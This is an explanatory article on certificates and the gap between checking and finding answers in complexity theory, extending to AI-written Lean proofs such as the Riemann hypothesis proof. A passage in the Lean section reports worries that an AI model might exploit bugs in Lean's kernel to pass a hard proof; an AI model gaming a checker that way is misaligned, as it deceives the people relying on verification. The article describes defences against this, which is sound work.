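# Short certificates and when checking an answer is easier than producing it

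## Problems, answers and certificates

In computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes, a certificate (or witness) is extra information that comes with an answer and lets a checker confirm it quickly. The checker is the person, program or AI model that decides whether to accept the answer. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take an hour, for example, but anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes of a finished one in a minute or so, because the finished grid is all the evidence needed. Formal proofs, which are written so that a machine can check them line by line, work the same way.

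Most work that people hand to one another comes with nothing like this. Someone can read a two-page summary of a long document in minutes and still know very little about whether it is right. The same is true of summaries by language models, the AI systems that produce text, which people now use both to write summaries and to check them. Complexity theory gives an exact account of what a solved puzzle has and a summary usually lacks. How far that account applies to prose and to language models is harder to say, and discussing it requires some vocabulary first.

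### Four tasks

The words "checking" and "generating" cover four different tasks, which the number 8,633 can illustrate. This number is composite, meaning it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A whole number above 1 that is not composite is prime.

- **Deciding whether an answer exists.** Does 8,633 have a factor other than 1 and itself? The reply is a yes or a no.
- **Finding an answer.** Which number is such a factor? Somebody who tries the primes in order, 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, fails 23 times before reaching 89, which goes in exactly 97 times.
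- **Checking a bare answer.** A colleague says "composite" and leaves the room. The checker now has an answer but no help with it, and has to decide the question from scratch.
- **Checking an answer that comes with a certificate.** The colleague says "composite, because 89 divides it". One division settles the matter.

For many problems, deciding whether a solution exists is nearly the same task as finding one, but sometimes deciding is easier. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official statement of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, notes that a fast method exists for deciding whether a number is composite, while a fast method for finding its factors seems unlikely. One can therefore know for certain that a large number has factors without knowing what they are.

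Whether an answer is bare depends on the question. If the request was for a factor, "89" is its own certificate. If the request was for the smallest factor above 1, "89" is bare, because the division shows that 89 is a factor but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The method that produced the answer matters too. As the reference entry *certificate of primality* notes, trial division leaves a certificate when the number is composite (the divisor it found) but none when the number is prime. For a prime, it leaves only a long record of failed divisions, and the only way to verify those is to repeat them.

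Frank Cole gave a well-known demonstration of a certificate at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, which *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975) retells. Cole had found that 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number, is composite, contrary to a conjecture some two centuries old. Without speaking, he wrote out the number, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 to get the same result, and convinced the audience in a few minutes. Finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

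### Polynomial time, P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists make the contrast precise by measuring work against the length of the input, which for 8,633 is four digits. They also study whole families of questions ("is m composite?", for every m), because any single question has a fixed answer that one could write down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed number k, it finishes within n^k + k steps on every input of length n.

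Long division passes this test because the number of digit operations in the schoolbook method grows roughly with the square of the length, so twice the digits means about four times the work. Trial division fails because, in the worst case, it has to try candidates up to the square root of the number. Every two extra digits mean ten times as many candidates, and a 40-digit number could require about 10^20 of them.

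P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time. Theorists treat "polynomial" as a stand-in for "practical", though some polynomial-time algorithms are impractical. Cook gives the example of an algorithm that needs n^100 steps, which nobody could run even on an input of length 10.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that is short and quick to check. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition, and not for "non-polynomial".) Cook's version uses a test R that takes the input w and a proposed certificate y. A problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time test R and a fixed number k such that, for every input w:

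the answer for w is "yes" if and only if there is a y, of length at most |w|^k, for which R(w, y) holds.

Here |w| is the length of w. For composite numbers, w is the number, y is a proposed factor, and the test is whether y lies strictly between 1 and w and divides w.

The "if and only if" means that every composite number has some y that passes and no prime has any, so nobody can trick the checker into a wrong "yes". But a rejection doesn't show that the number is prime. If the colleague offers 83 instead of 89, the division leaves a remainder of 1 and the checker rightly rejects the certificate, even though 8,633 is composite. The definition of NP allows for this, because a "yes" instance needs only one certificate that passes.

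The definition does not require the certificate to be easy to find. Lecture notes from Purdue (2018) describe the checker as having a "managerial" viewpoint, in that it inspects a proposed proof supplied by somebody else rather than working out the answer itself. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can settle the question alone in polynomial time can ignore the certificate.

coNP is the mirror image, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have a short certificate that is quick to check. Turn the question round and ask "is 8,633 prime?". The answer is now "no", and 89 certifies it just as well as before. So "is n composite?" is in NP and "is n prime?" is in coNP, and so far these are two descriptions of one fact.

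### "There is" and "for every"

The definitions of NP and coNP differ in their quantifiers, the logicians' term for phrases such as "there is" and "for every". One example is enough to prove the claim "there is a flaw in this". The claim "there is no flaw in this" covers every place where a flaw might be, so checking any one of them proves almost nothing. The definition of NP contains the words "there is a y", and the certificate is that y.

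Lance Fortnow's primer in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a program can check it by looking up each of the 44,850 pairs. But if no such group exists, nobody knows of a short certificate that would prove it in general. The search for such groups, with the size of the group left open, is one of the NP-complete problems. These are the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. According to Cook, theorists do not expect "no" answers to these problems to have short certificates.

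Some "for every" statements do have short certificates. One is "97 is prime", which means that every number from 2 to 96 fails to divide 97. Pratt showed that every prime p has a short proof that it is prime, of at most about 4 log₂ p lines. For 97, the proof amounts to the number 5 and the fact that 96 is built from the primes 2 and 3. The checker raises 5 to the powers 96, 48 and 32 and divides each result by 97, which leaves remainders of 1, 96 and 35. Since only the first remainder is 1, no power of 5 below the 96th leaves a remainder of 1, and by a theorem of number theory this can happen only if 97 is prime. Compositeness is therefore in both NP and coNP. The statement "89 is the smallest factor of 8,633" also has a certificate after all, which is the full factorisation, 89 × 97, with a proof that each factor is prime.

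But somebody had to find that theorem. The certificate for a "there is" statement is the thing that exists, while a "for every" statement has a certificate only if the cases share some structure that a short argument can exploit. Pratt already reported the conjecture that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that for some problems no such argument exists.

The statement "there is an answer that beats all others" combines "there is" with "for every", because the answer must be better than every alternative. Producing the supposed winner supplies the answer but doesn't show that it beats every alternative. Theorists sort problems by how many alternating layers of this kind their definitions need, and they call the resulting classes the polynomial hierarchy. Most of them think that one cannot, in general, rewrite such a statement with fewer layers. When William Gasarch asked his colleagues about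 this for Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, 88 of the 103 who replied took that view.

### The P versus NP question

The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, given a certificate, can also be decided quickly. If the classes were equal, certificates could be found quickly too, because Cook shows that a polynomial-time method for deciding NP problems could be turned into one for producing their certificates. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, describe the question for newspaper readers as whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find it.

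Whether P equals NP is still an open question in December 2026, after a year in which AI systems settled several famous, closely related problems. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ. In Gasarch's 2018 poll, 109 of 124 respondents (88%) said so, up from 61% in 2002 and 83% in 2012. Among the people he knew to have thought seriously about the problem, the figure was 99%. This is opinion, and some of it rests on little more than the failure of many clever people to find a fast algorithm, but it has persisted despite recent surprises. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says his confidence fell from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long the hardest problems in NP must take to solve. It rose to 96% when they proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

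The current disagreement is about when a proof will come. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A week earlier, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that for the first time he feels one "is not far".

*Respect the P v NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2026) separates the formal conjecture from the looser idea that whatever we can verify efficiently we can also compute efficiently. The distinction is probably useful to anyone applying these ideas outside mathematics. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, or P might differ from NP while ordinary software handles well the cases people care about. So even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that any particular answer is hard to find, or that checking an answer is always easier than finding it, since for some tasks checking is harder.

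### An inquiry report and its summary

Suppose a public inquiry into a railway accident produces a report of 1,000 numbered passages, each 100 words long, and an official writes a summary of it that makes 20 claims. The report is the source, meaning the document being summarized. At 250 words a minute, the source takes six hours and forty minutes to read, and the summary takes a minute or two.

The summary is **faithful** if the source supports every claim in it, whether or not those claims are true. Suppose one claim is that in March the operator received a written warning about a signal. If passage 212 records this warning, the source supports the claim. If the warning did arrive in March but the inquiry never mentioned it, the claim is true but the summary is unfaithful. If the inquiry got the month wrong and the summary repeats the mistake, the claim is false but the summary may still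 be faithful.

The summary is **adequate** if it leaves out nothing its reader needed, given its length, since 20 claims cannot cover everything in 1,000 passages. It can omit a witness's job title, but it is inadequate if it omits the ignored warning while including the dates of the hearings. Adequacy also depends on the reader. The same 20 claims might be enough for a minister who has to decide whether to reopen the line, but not for a lawyer who acts for the injured.

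A summary can have either property without the other. Twenty accurate statements about the inquiry's procedure would make a faithful but useless summary. Another summary might cover everything the minister needed but misdate the warning, putting it in May instead of March. A summary is faithful if every claim in it has support in the source, and adequate if it includes every point in the source that the reader needed and the length had room for. Both are "for every" conditions, but faithfulness ranges over 20 claims that the checker can see on the page, while adequacy ranges over 1,000 passages, most of which a reader of the summary will never open.

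"Supports" and "needed" are judgements, not exact tests like division, so these properties do not fall inside NP or coNP in the strict sense. We can still separate the four tasks and count how much a checker has to read. Deciding whether a faithful summary of 20 claims exists is trivial, since one could copy out 20 plain findings. Writing one that is also adequate requires reading the source and thinking about the reader. Checking the bare summary means going through up to 100,000 words with 20 claims in mind. If the official attaches two passage numbers to each claim, and those passages are enough to support it, the checker can confirm faithfulness by reading 40 passages, or 4,000 words, which takes about 16 minutes. Those passages do not show what the official left out.

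## How much harder finding is than checking

Proving that finding an answer is harder than checking it requires an upper bound on the work of checking and a lower bound on the work of finding. An algorithm gives an upper bound by showing that a task takes at most a certain amount of work. A lower bound shows that the task takes at least a certain amount with any possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. Good upper bounds on checking are common, but strong lower bounds on finding are rare, so most statements about the size of the gap rest on conjectures. Three of the most widely used conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026. In November, OpenAI proved a gap for one everyday task, matrix multiplication.

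### Multiplying matrices and checking the product

The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, A and B, combines every row of A with every column of B. Each of the n² entries in the result takes n multiplications, so the whole calculation takes n³, or a billion for tables with 1,000 rows.

Suppose a colleague hands over a third table, C, and says that it is the product. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check C without multiplying A by B:

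1. Toss a coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two columns. If they differ anywhere, reject C. If they agree, accept it or start again with new coin tosses.

Multiplying a table by a single column takes only n² multiplications, so one round takes about 3n², or three million for 1,000 rows. A correct C always passes, and a wrong C fails each round with probability at least one half. To see why, suppose C is wrong in row i and column j, and every coin except the jth has landed. Switching the jth coin between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two columns in row i by exactly the error in that entry. The error isn't zero, so the columns can agree in row i for at most one of the two outcomes. The probability that a wrong C passes 20 rounds is below one in a million.

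For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the colleague writes 51 instead of 50. Multiplying the column (0, 1) by B and then by A gives (22, 50), but multiplying it by the colleague's matrix gives (22, 51), which exposes the mistake. The column (1, 1) also exposes it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) do not.

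The colleague supplied only the answer C, without a certificate. The coin tosses make it possible to check C with little computation, but with a small chance of error that the definition of NP does not allow.

Until recently nobody could prove that multiplying matrices was any harder than checking the product. Theorists measure the difficulty of multiplying by the exponent ω, which *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) defines as the smallest power of n (strictly, the limit of such powers) that suffices for the number of arithmetic operations. Volker Strassen showed in the 1960s that ω is below 2.81, and later work lowered the bound to 2.371177. Many researchers were confident that ω was 2, which would make multiplying almost as fast as checking. OpenAI lowered the bound to 9/4 in October 2026 and proved on 24 November that it can go no lower. This contradicts the old conjecture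 that one can multiply matrices about as fast as one can write down their entries (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Aaronson had not expected a proof of any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP.

Multiplying therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, while checking takes about n². Ignoring constant factors, multiplying takes longer by a factor of about the fourth root of n, which is only ten at 10,000 rows.

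### Three numbers that sum to zero

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n integers contains three that add up to zero. If it does, those three numbers are a certificate, and checking them takes two additions. The textbook method for deciding takes about n² steps, and decades of work produced only slight savings. Researchers came to rely on the 3SUM hypothesis, which states that no method can solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero.

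Anthropic's model Claude found such a method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gives a running time of n^1.9992. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the length of the shortest route between every two points of a network. The same technique solves it in n^2.9995 steps, although the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent from 3 by any fixed amount. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

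These savings are tiny. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n², and the new method's overheads would easily outweigh that saving. But the hypotheses ruled out any such improvement, however small, and more are already appearing. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extends the approach to sums of any larger fixed odd number of terms.

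Marco Carmosino and colleagues found in 2016 that a certificate that no triple works can be checked in about n^1.5 steps, even though there are about n³ triples to exclude. *On problems equivalent to (min,+)-convolution* (2017) goes through their argument for a version with three lists, in which a solution is a number a from the first list, b from the second and c from the third with a + b = c.

The certificate consists of a prime p, no larger than about n^1.5, and a list of all the "suspects", the triples for which p divides a + b − c. Every true solution is a suspect, because its a + b − c is zero, which p divides. The checker uses the fast Fourier transform to count the suspects from the remainders after division by p, without going through the triples one by one. It then confirms that the list contains that many different suspects, so none is missing, and that none of them is a true solution.

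For the lists {1, 5}, {2, 9} and {4, 20}, with p = 5, only two of the eight triples (a, b, c) satisfy a + b ≡ c (mod p). They are (1, 9, 20) and (5, 9, 4). Neither satisfies a + b = c, because 1 + 9 = 10 and 5 + 9 = 14, so there is no solution.

The certificate is short because a non-zero number has few prime divisors. If there is no solution, all n³ values of a + b − c are non-zero. On average, each of the n^1.5 candidate primes therefore has roughly n^1.5 suspects (values it divides), and at least one prime has no more than the average.

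If the 3SUM hypothesis had been true, deciding would have taken about √n times as many steps as checking a "no". The known methods are still almost that far apart, at about 10^12 steps against 10^9 for a million numbers, but the reason for thinking the gap is permanent is gone. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests conjecturing instead that no method beats n^1.5, "at least until AI gives" something slightly better. A method that reached n^1.5 would close the gap for "no" answers.

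Gasarch also explains why the evidence for these hypotheses was always weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which is one of his reasons for doubting that such a method exists. By his count, only 15 to 20 problems are linked to 3SUM in this way. People were confident in the hypothesis mostly because many had tried to refute it and failed.

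### Satisfiability

Satisfiability is the standard example of a large gap between finding and checking. In 3-SAT, one version of the problem, the input is a formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with at most three variables. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Such a choice is the certificate. A checker reads the formula once, so its work grows in proportion to the formula's length.

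With n variables there are 2^n possible choices. At a billion choices a second, trying them all for 100 variables would take about 40 trillion years. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 search algorithm that replaces the 2 with the golden ratio, about 1.618. That would cut the time to about 25,000 years, but the exponent is still proportional to n.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that this is unavoidable. Their exponential time hypothesis states that there is some constant c above zero for which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about

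2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where the O stands for a constant factor. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published an elementary proof, which takes 18 pages, as John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

The claimed speedup would appear only on enormous inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the OpenAI paper's own parameters to calculate when its algorithm stops being exhaustive search. The version that attains the stated bound still tries everything on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The version in the main text does so below 2^(10^10) variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Anthropic's algorithm has a similar problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, tuned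 it until, on one favourable kind of formula, it would overtake the best older methods at about 2^420 clauses, down from 2^33858. He argues that better constants won't close the remaining gap, because it comes from the algorithm's structure.

The refutation changed what we can assume about the gap between finding and checking, but it did not change the difficulty of any satisfiability problem that anyone can write down.

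The new methods also limit how large the gap can be in general. A checker that runs for t steps can read at most t bits of certificate, so trying every certificate takes about 2^t attempts. Strassle (2026) proves in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* that there is always a faster method, with an exponent that shrinks relative to t as t grows. But t counts the checker's steps, which can far exceed the number of choices in the certificate. For the travelling salesman problem on n cities, the checker may have to read a table of n² distances, so the theorem does not improve on the best known method, which takes about 2^n steps. Fortnow points out that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for this problem either.

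Known lower bounds for satisfiability are much weaker than this might suggest. In June 2026 Computational Complexity listed "SAT doesn't have quadratic algorithms" among the statements that should be vastly easier to prove than P ≠ NP but that nobody knew how to prove. The enormous gap in the textbook example is therefore assumed, unlike the small gap for matrices, which has been proved.

### Older claims that no longer hold

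For two decades, researchers used these hypotheses to argue that other problems were probably hard. They showed that a fast method for a new problem would give a fast method for 3-SAT or 3SUM. Those proofs are still valid, but we can no longer conclude from them that the new problems are probably hard, although they may be hard for another reason.

Some of the affected claims concern the value of certificates. Lingas (2020), in *Consequences of APSP, triangle detection, and 3SUM hardness*, derived from the three hypotheses that a program can do more in a given time with a few correctly guessed bits than without them. The premises of that derivation no longer hold. Carmosino and colleagues had proposed that confirming that a formula has no satisfying assignment takes nearly 2^n steps, even with a certificate. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026) notes that this is now false. The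 new algorithms decide the question faster than that without a certificate. The n^1.5 certificates for 3SUM are unaffected because they do not depend on a hypothesis.

| Older claim | What it rested on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM takes n² steps, and all-pairs shortest paths n³, up to tiny savings | The hypotheses themselves | False |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0 | The exponential time hypothesis itself | False |
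| Colouring n points with three colours, so that linked points differ, takes at least 2^(cn) steps | Exponential time hypothesis | No longer follows; a slightly weaker bound has support |
| Trying all groups of k people is essentially the best way to find k mutual friends | Exponential time hypothesis | No longer follows, though nobody knows a much faster way |

The "slightly weaker bound" comes from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990. It rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) on formulas of length L, for every fixed ε above zero. OpenAI's algorithm is just slow enough to be consistent with it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old results carry over with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Writers can often still call a problem "conditionally hard" if they name the Satisfiability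 Hypothesis as the condition, though the Exponential Time Hypothesis also looked safe until this autumn.

### What the proof of VP ≠ VNP settles

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture is an analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. VP contains the formulas you can build with a small number of these operations, while VNP contains those you get by summing a simple term over a possibly enormous number of cases.

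Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) illustrates the difference with two very similar formulas. To compute the permanent of a square table, you pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the numbers together, and add up these products over all the ways of picking. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. The minus signs allow cancellations that make the determinant much faster to compute. For a 30 × 30 table, it takes about 810,000 operations, while a standard formula for the permanent takes roughly 970 billion. VP ≠ VNP is the conjecture that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps.

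This does not imply P ≠ NP, although a version of P ≠ NP for circuits is known to imply VP ≠ VNP. In some number systems, that implication also depends on a further conjecture. An ordinary program might use shortcuts that the new theorem doesn't cover, because it can inspect and rearrange the individual digits of its input, which a circuit of additions and multiplications cannot do.

VP ≠ VNP is a lower bound on adding up over every case, not on finding one certificate, which is often much easier. If the table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways of giving every worker a different job. A standard algorithm finds one such arrangement in polynomial time, but counting all of them appears to be very hard.

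### P versus NP and typical instances

The P versus NP question remains open. The exponential time hypothesis would have implied P ≠ NP, so its failure removes one possible reason to believe the classes differ, but it does not show that they are equal. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are still far from polynomial. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) observed that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

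A proof of P ≠ NP would mean that every polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability gets some formulas wrong. It would not show how many, or whether anyone would ever encounter one. Such a proof concerns only the worst case, so, as Computational Complexity noted, it is compatible with programs that work well in practice.

How hard it typically is to find a factor of a large number depends on how the number is chosen. Much of cryptography has relied on the difficulty of factoring a product of two large primes, so numbers taken from encryption keys are hard to factor. But about 88% of all whole numbers have a prime factor below 100, so if a number is picked at random, trying the 25 primes below 100 will usually find a factor, however long the number is.

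Cryptography requires someone to be able to quickly generate a random problem along with its solution, such as the product of two primes along with the primes themselves. The problem must nearly always be hard for nearly everyone else to solve. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would guarantee that such problems exist. P ≠ NP would also leave open how much harder finding a solution is than checking one in the worst case, since finding it could take n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than 2^n.

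If P = NP, the gap between finding and checking would be at most polynomial for every problem in NP, but it could still be large. Checking a solution to a formula might take n steps, while finding one might take n³ steps or far more. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer whom Basu and Sabin interviewed, expects that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

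P = NP would also have consequences beyond NP. A fast method for "there is" questions also answers "for every" questions, because one can ask whether there is a counterexample. Applying it repeatedly would remove the alternating layers of the polynomial hierarchy one at a time, so finding the best of all alternatives would take polynomial time too, provided that a program can quickly compare any two of them. For the inquiry summary, an algorithm could search for the most adequate set of 20 claims only if somebody first wrote down an exact test of what the minister needed to know, and P = NP would not supply that test.

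## What makes a proof or a test suite cheap to check

In every problem so far, somebody had fixed the question before the checking began. In practice, the person accepting an answer also has to make sure that the evidence supports the right claim. The cost of accepting an answer is then roughly

L × c + s

where L is the number of steps in the certificate, c is the cost of checking one step, and s is the cost of making sure that those steps support the statement somebody wanted. Checking is cheap when this total is far below the cost of finding the answer, which generally takes three conditions:

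1. The certificate is short relative to the search it replaces.
2. A checker can test each step by rule, without using judgement.
3. The statement checked is the one wanted.

Cole's multiplication met all three conditions. The audience could check one product instead of repeating a search that had taken him three years of Sundays, the check needed only school arithmetic, and everyone in the room knew what "composite" meant. The definition of NP requires a short certificate and a mechanical test, but it doesn't state the third condition because the input is already the question. When the statement being checked differs from the question someone meant to ask, the certificate is worthless to them even if every step is correct.

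### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½. The zeros are the inputs at which the function equals zero, and they govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. A referee who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to read that many.

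The proof was still easy to check because it is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, proving "if A then B" means writing a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a later line applies that function, the checker confirms that the input is a proof of A and treats the output as a proof of B. Every step comes down to a comparison of this kind, made by a small program called the kernel. The rest of the system, including any AI model that writes proofs, does not need to be reliable. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms".

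Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in Lean match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions satisfactorily. The first was the easiest here, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists had vetted. For the second, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

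The third question matters because a long file can change a definition without readers noticing, so that a famous name refers to something trivial. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that states the theorem, imports only Mathlib and leaves the proof blank. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in the challenge file. A proof can also be unsound because it relies on an added assumption. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

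Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Over the summer, some people worried that a model asked for a hard proof might look for such a bug instead. Breitner has not seen a model do this without being told to, but he supervised Claude in writing a checker called con-leche and a proof that it is sound. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

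This is slightly circular, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A compiler bug could also undermine a program whose design is flawless. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes the remedy as running several checkers written in different programming languages, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the source files could not have interfered.

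Compiling a proof takes longer than checking it because the source leaves many routine steps implicit, and compiling fills them in. The expanded version of Alpöge's proof takes up 62 gigabytes. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports compile times for this proof and for a later, shorter version. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the fullest set of checks on the shorter version.

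| Check | Proof | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Original, 17 million lines | 21 hours on a powerful rented server | Jay |
| nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust | Original | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | Sutherland |
| con-leche | Original | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Sutherland |
| Compiling | Compact, 76,000 lines | 1 to 2 hours on a 12-core machine | Jay |
| Comparing the statements and running six checkers | Compact | 5 hours | Rubinstein |

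The last figure is high partly because Lean's own kernels use only one thread. An expert and an AI model had worked for months to find the proof, so 17 million lines can count as short if a machine reads them.

Some runs did not accept the proof. Older copies of con-leche and its Rust translation could not process the original because they did not support one construction in it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Neither result counts against the proof, since a checker may fail to accept a certificate only because it cannot process it.

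The first certificate was also far longer than necessary. Volunteers tried to trim it by deleting unused code, but Jay reports that they could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite that is less than half a per cent as long. The theorem statements are identical to the originals, so nobody had to vet them again. The same theorem can have certificates of different lengths, and finding a short one takes a separate search.

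None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems, but so far it derives the result from thirteen hypotheses that it does not itself prove.

### Reading the statement

People still had to read one sentence. In words, Mathlib's version is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. A reader has to know that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The reader also has to know that 1 is excluded because zeta ordinarily has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The reader has to trust Mathlib's definition of zeta as well.

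It is easy to misstate a theorem in Lean. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because it lets a, b and c all be 0. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If somebody added a condition that no number satisfies, the theorem would be true, a proof would take one line, and every checker would accept it.

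The amount of reading needed to check a formal statement varies widely. A current proposal for stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what that proof proves, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is good evidence that the formal statement is true, but weaker evidence that it matches the classification mathematicians had in mind.

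The Lean code attached to a paper may also prove less than the paper does. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October, about 38 came with code that does not state the main result. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main result in those cases, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that it did. One of those papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

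### Proofs in prose

Most mathematical proofs are still prose for other mathematicians. OpenAI's October release included a proof of only nine pages that rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, which specialists had tried to exclude for decades. These are hypothetical zeros, extremely close to 1, of functions related to zeta. If they existed, they would spoil estimates of how primes are spread over sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

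*On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist* (Banks, 2026) explains how the proof works. The proof assumes that such a zero exists and constructs a nonzero whole number. A direct estimate shows that this number is fairly small. But the supposed zero would force high powers of many primes to divide the number, making it larger than the estimate allows, so the zero cannot exist.

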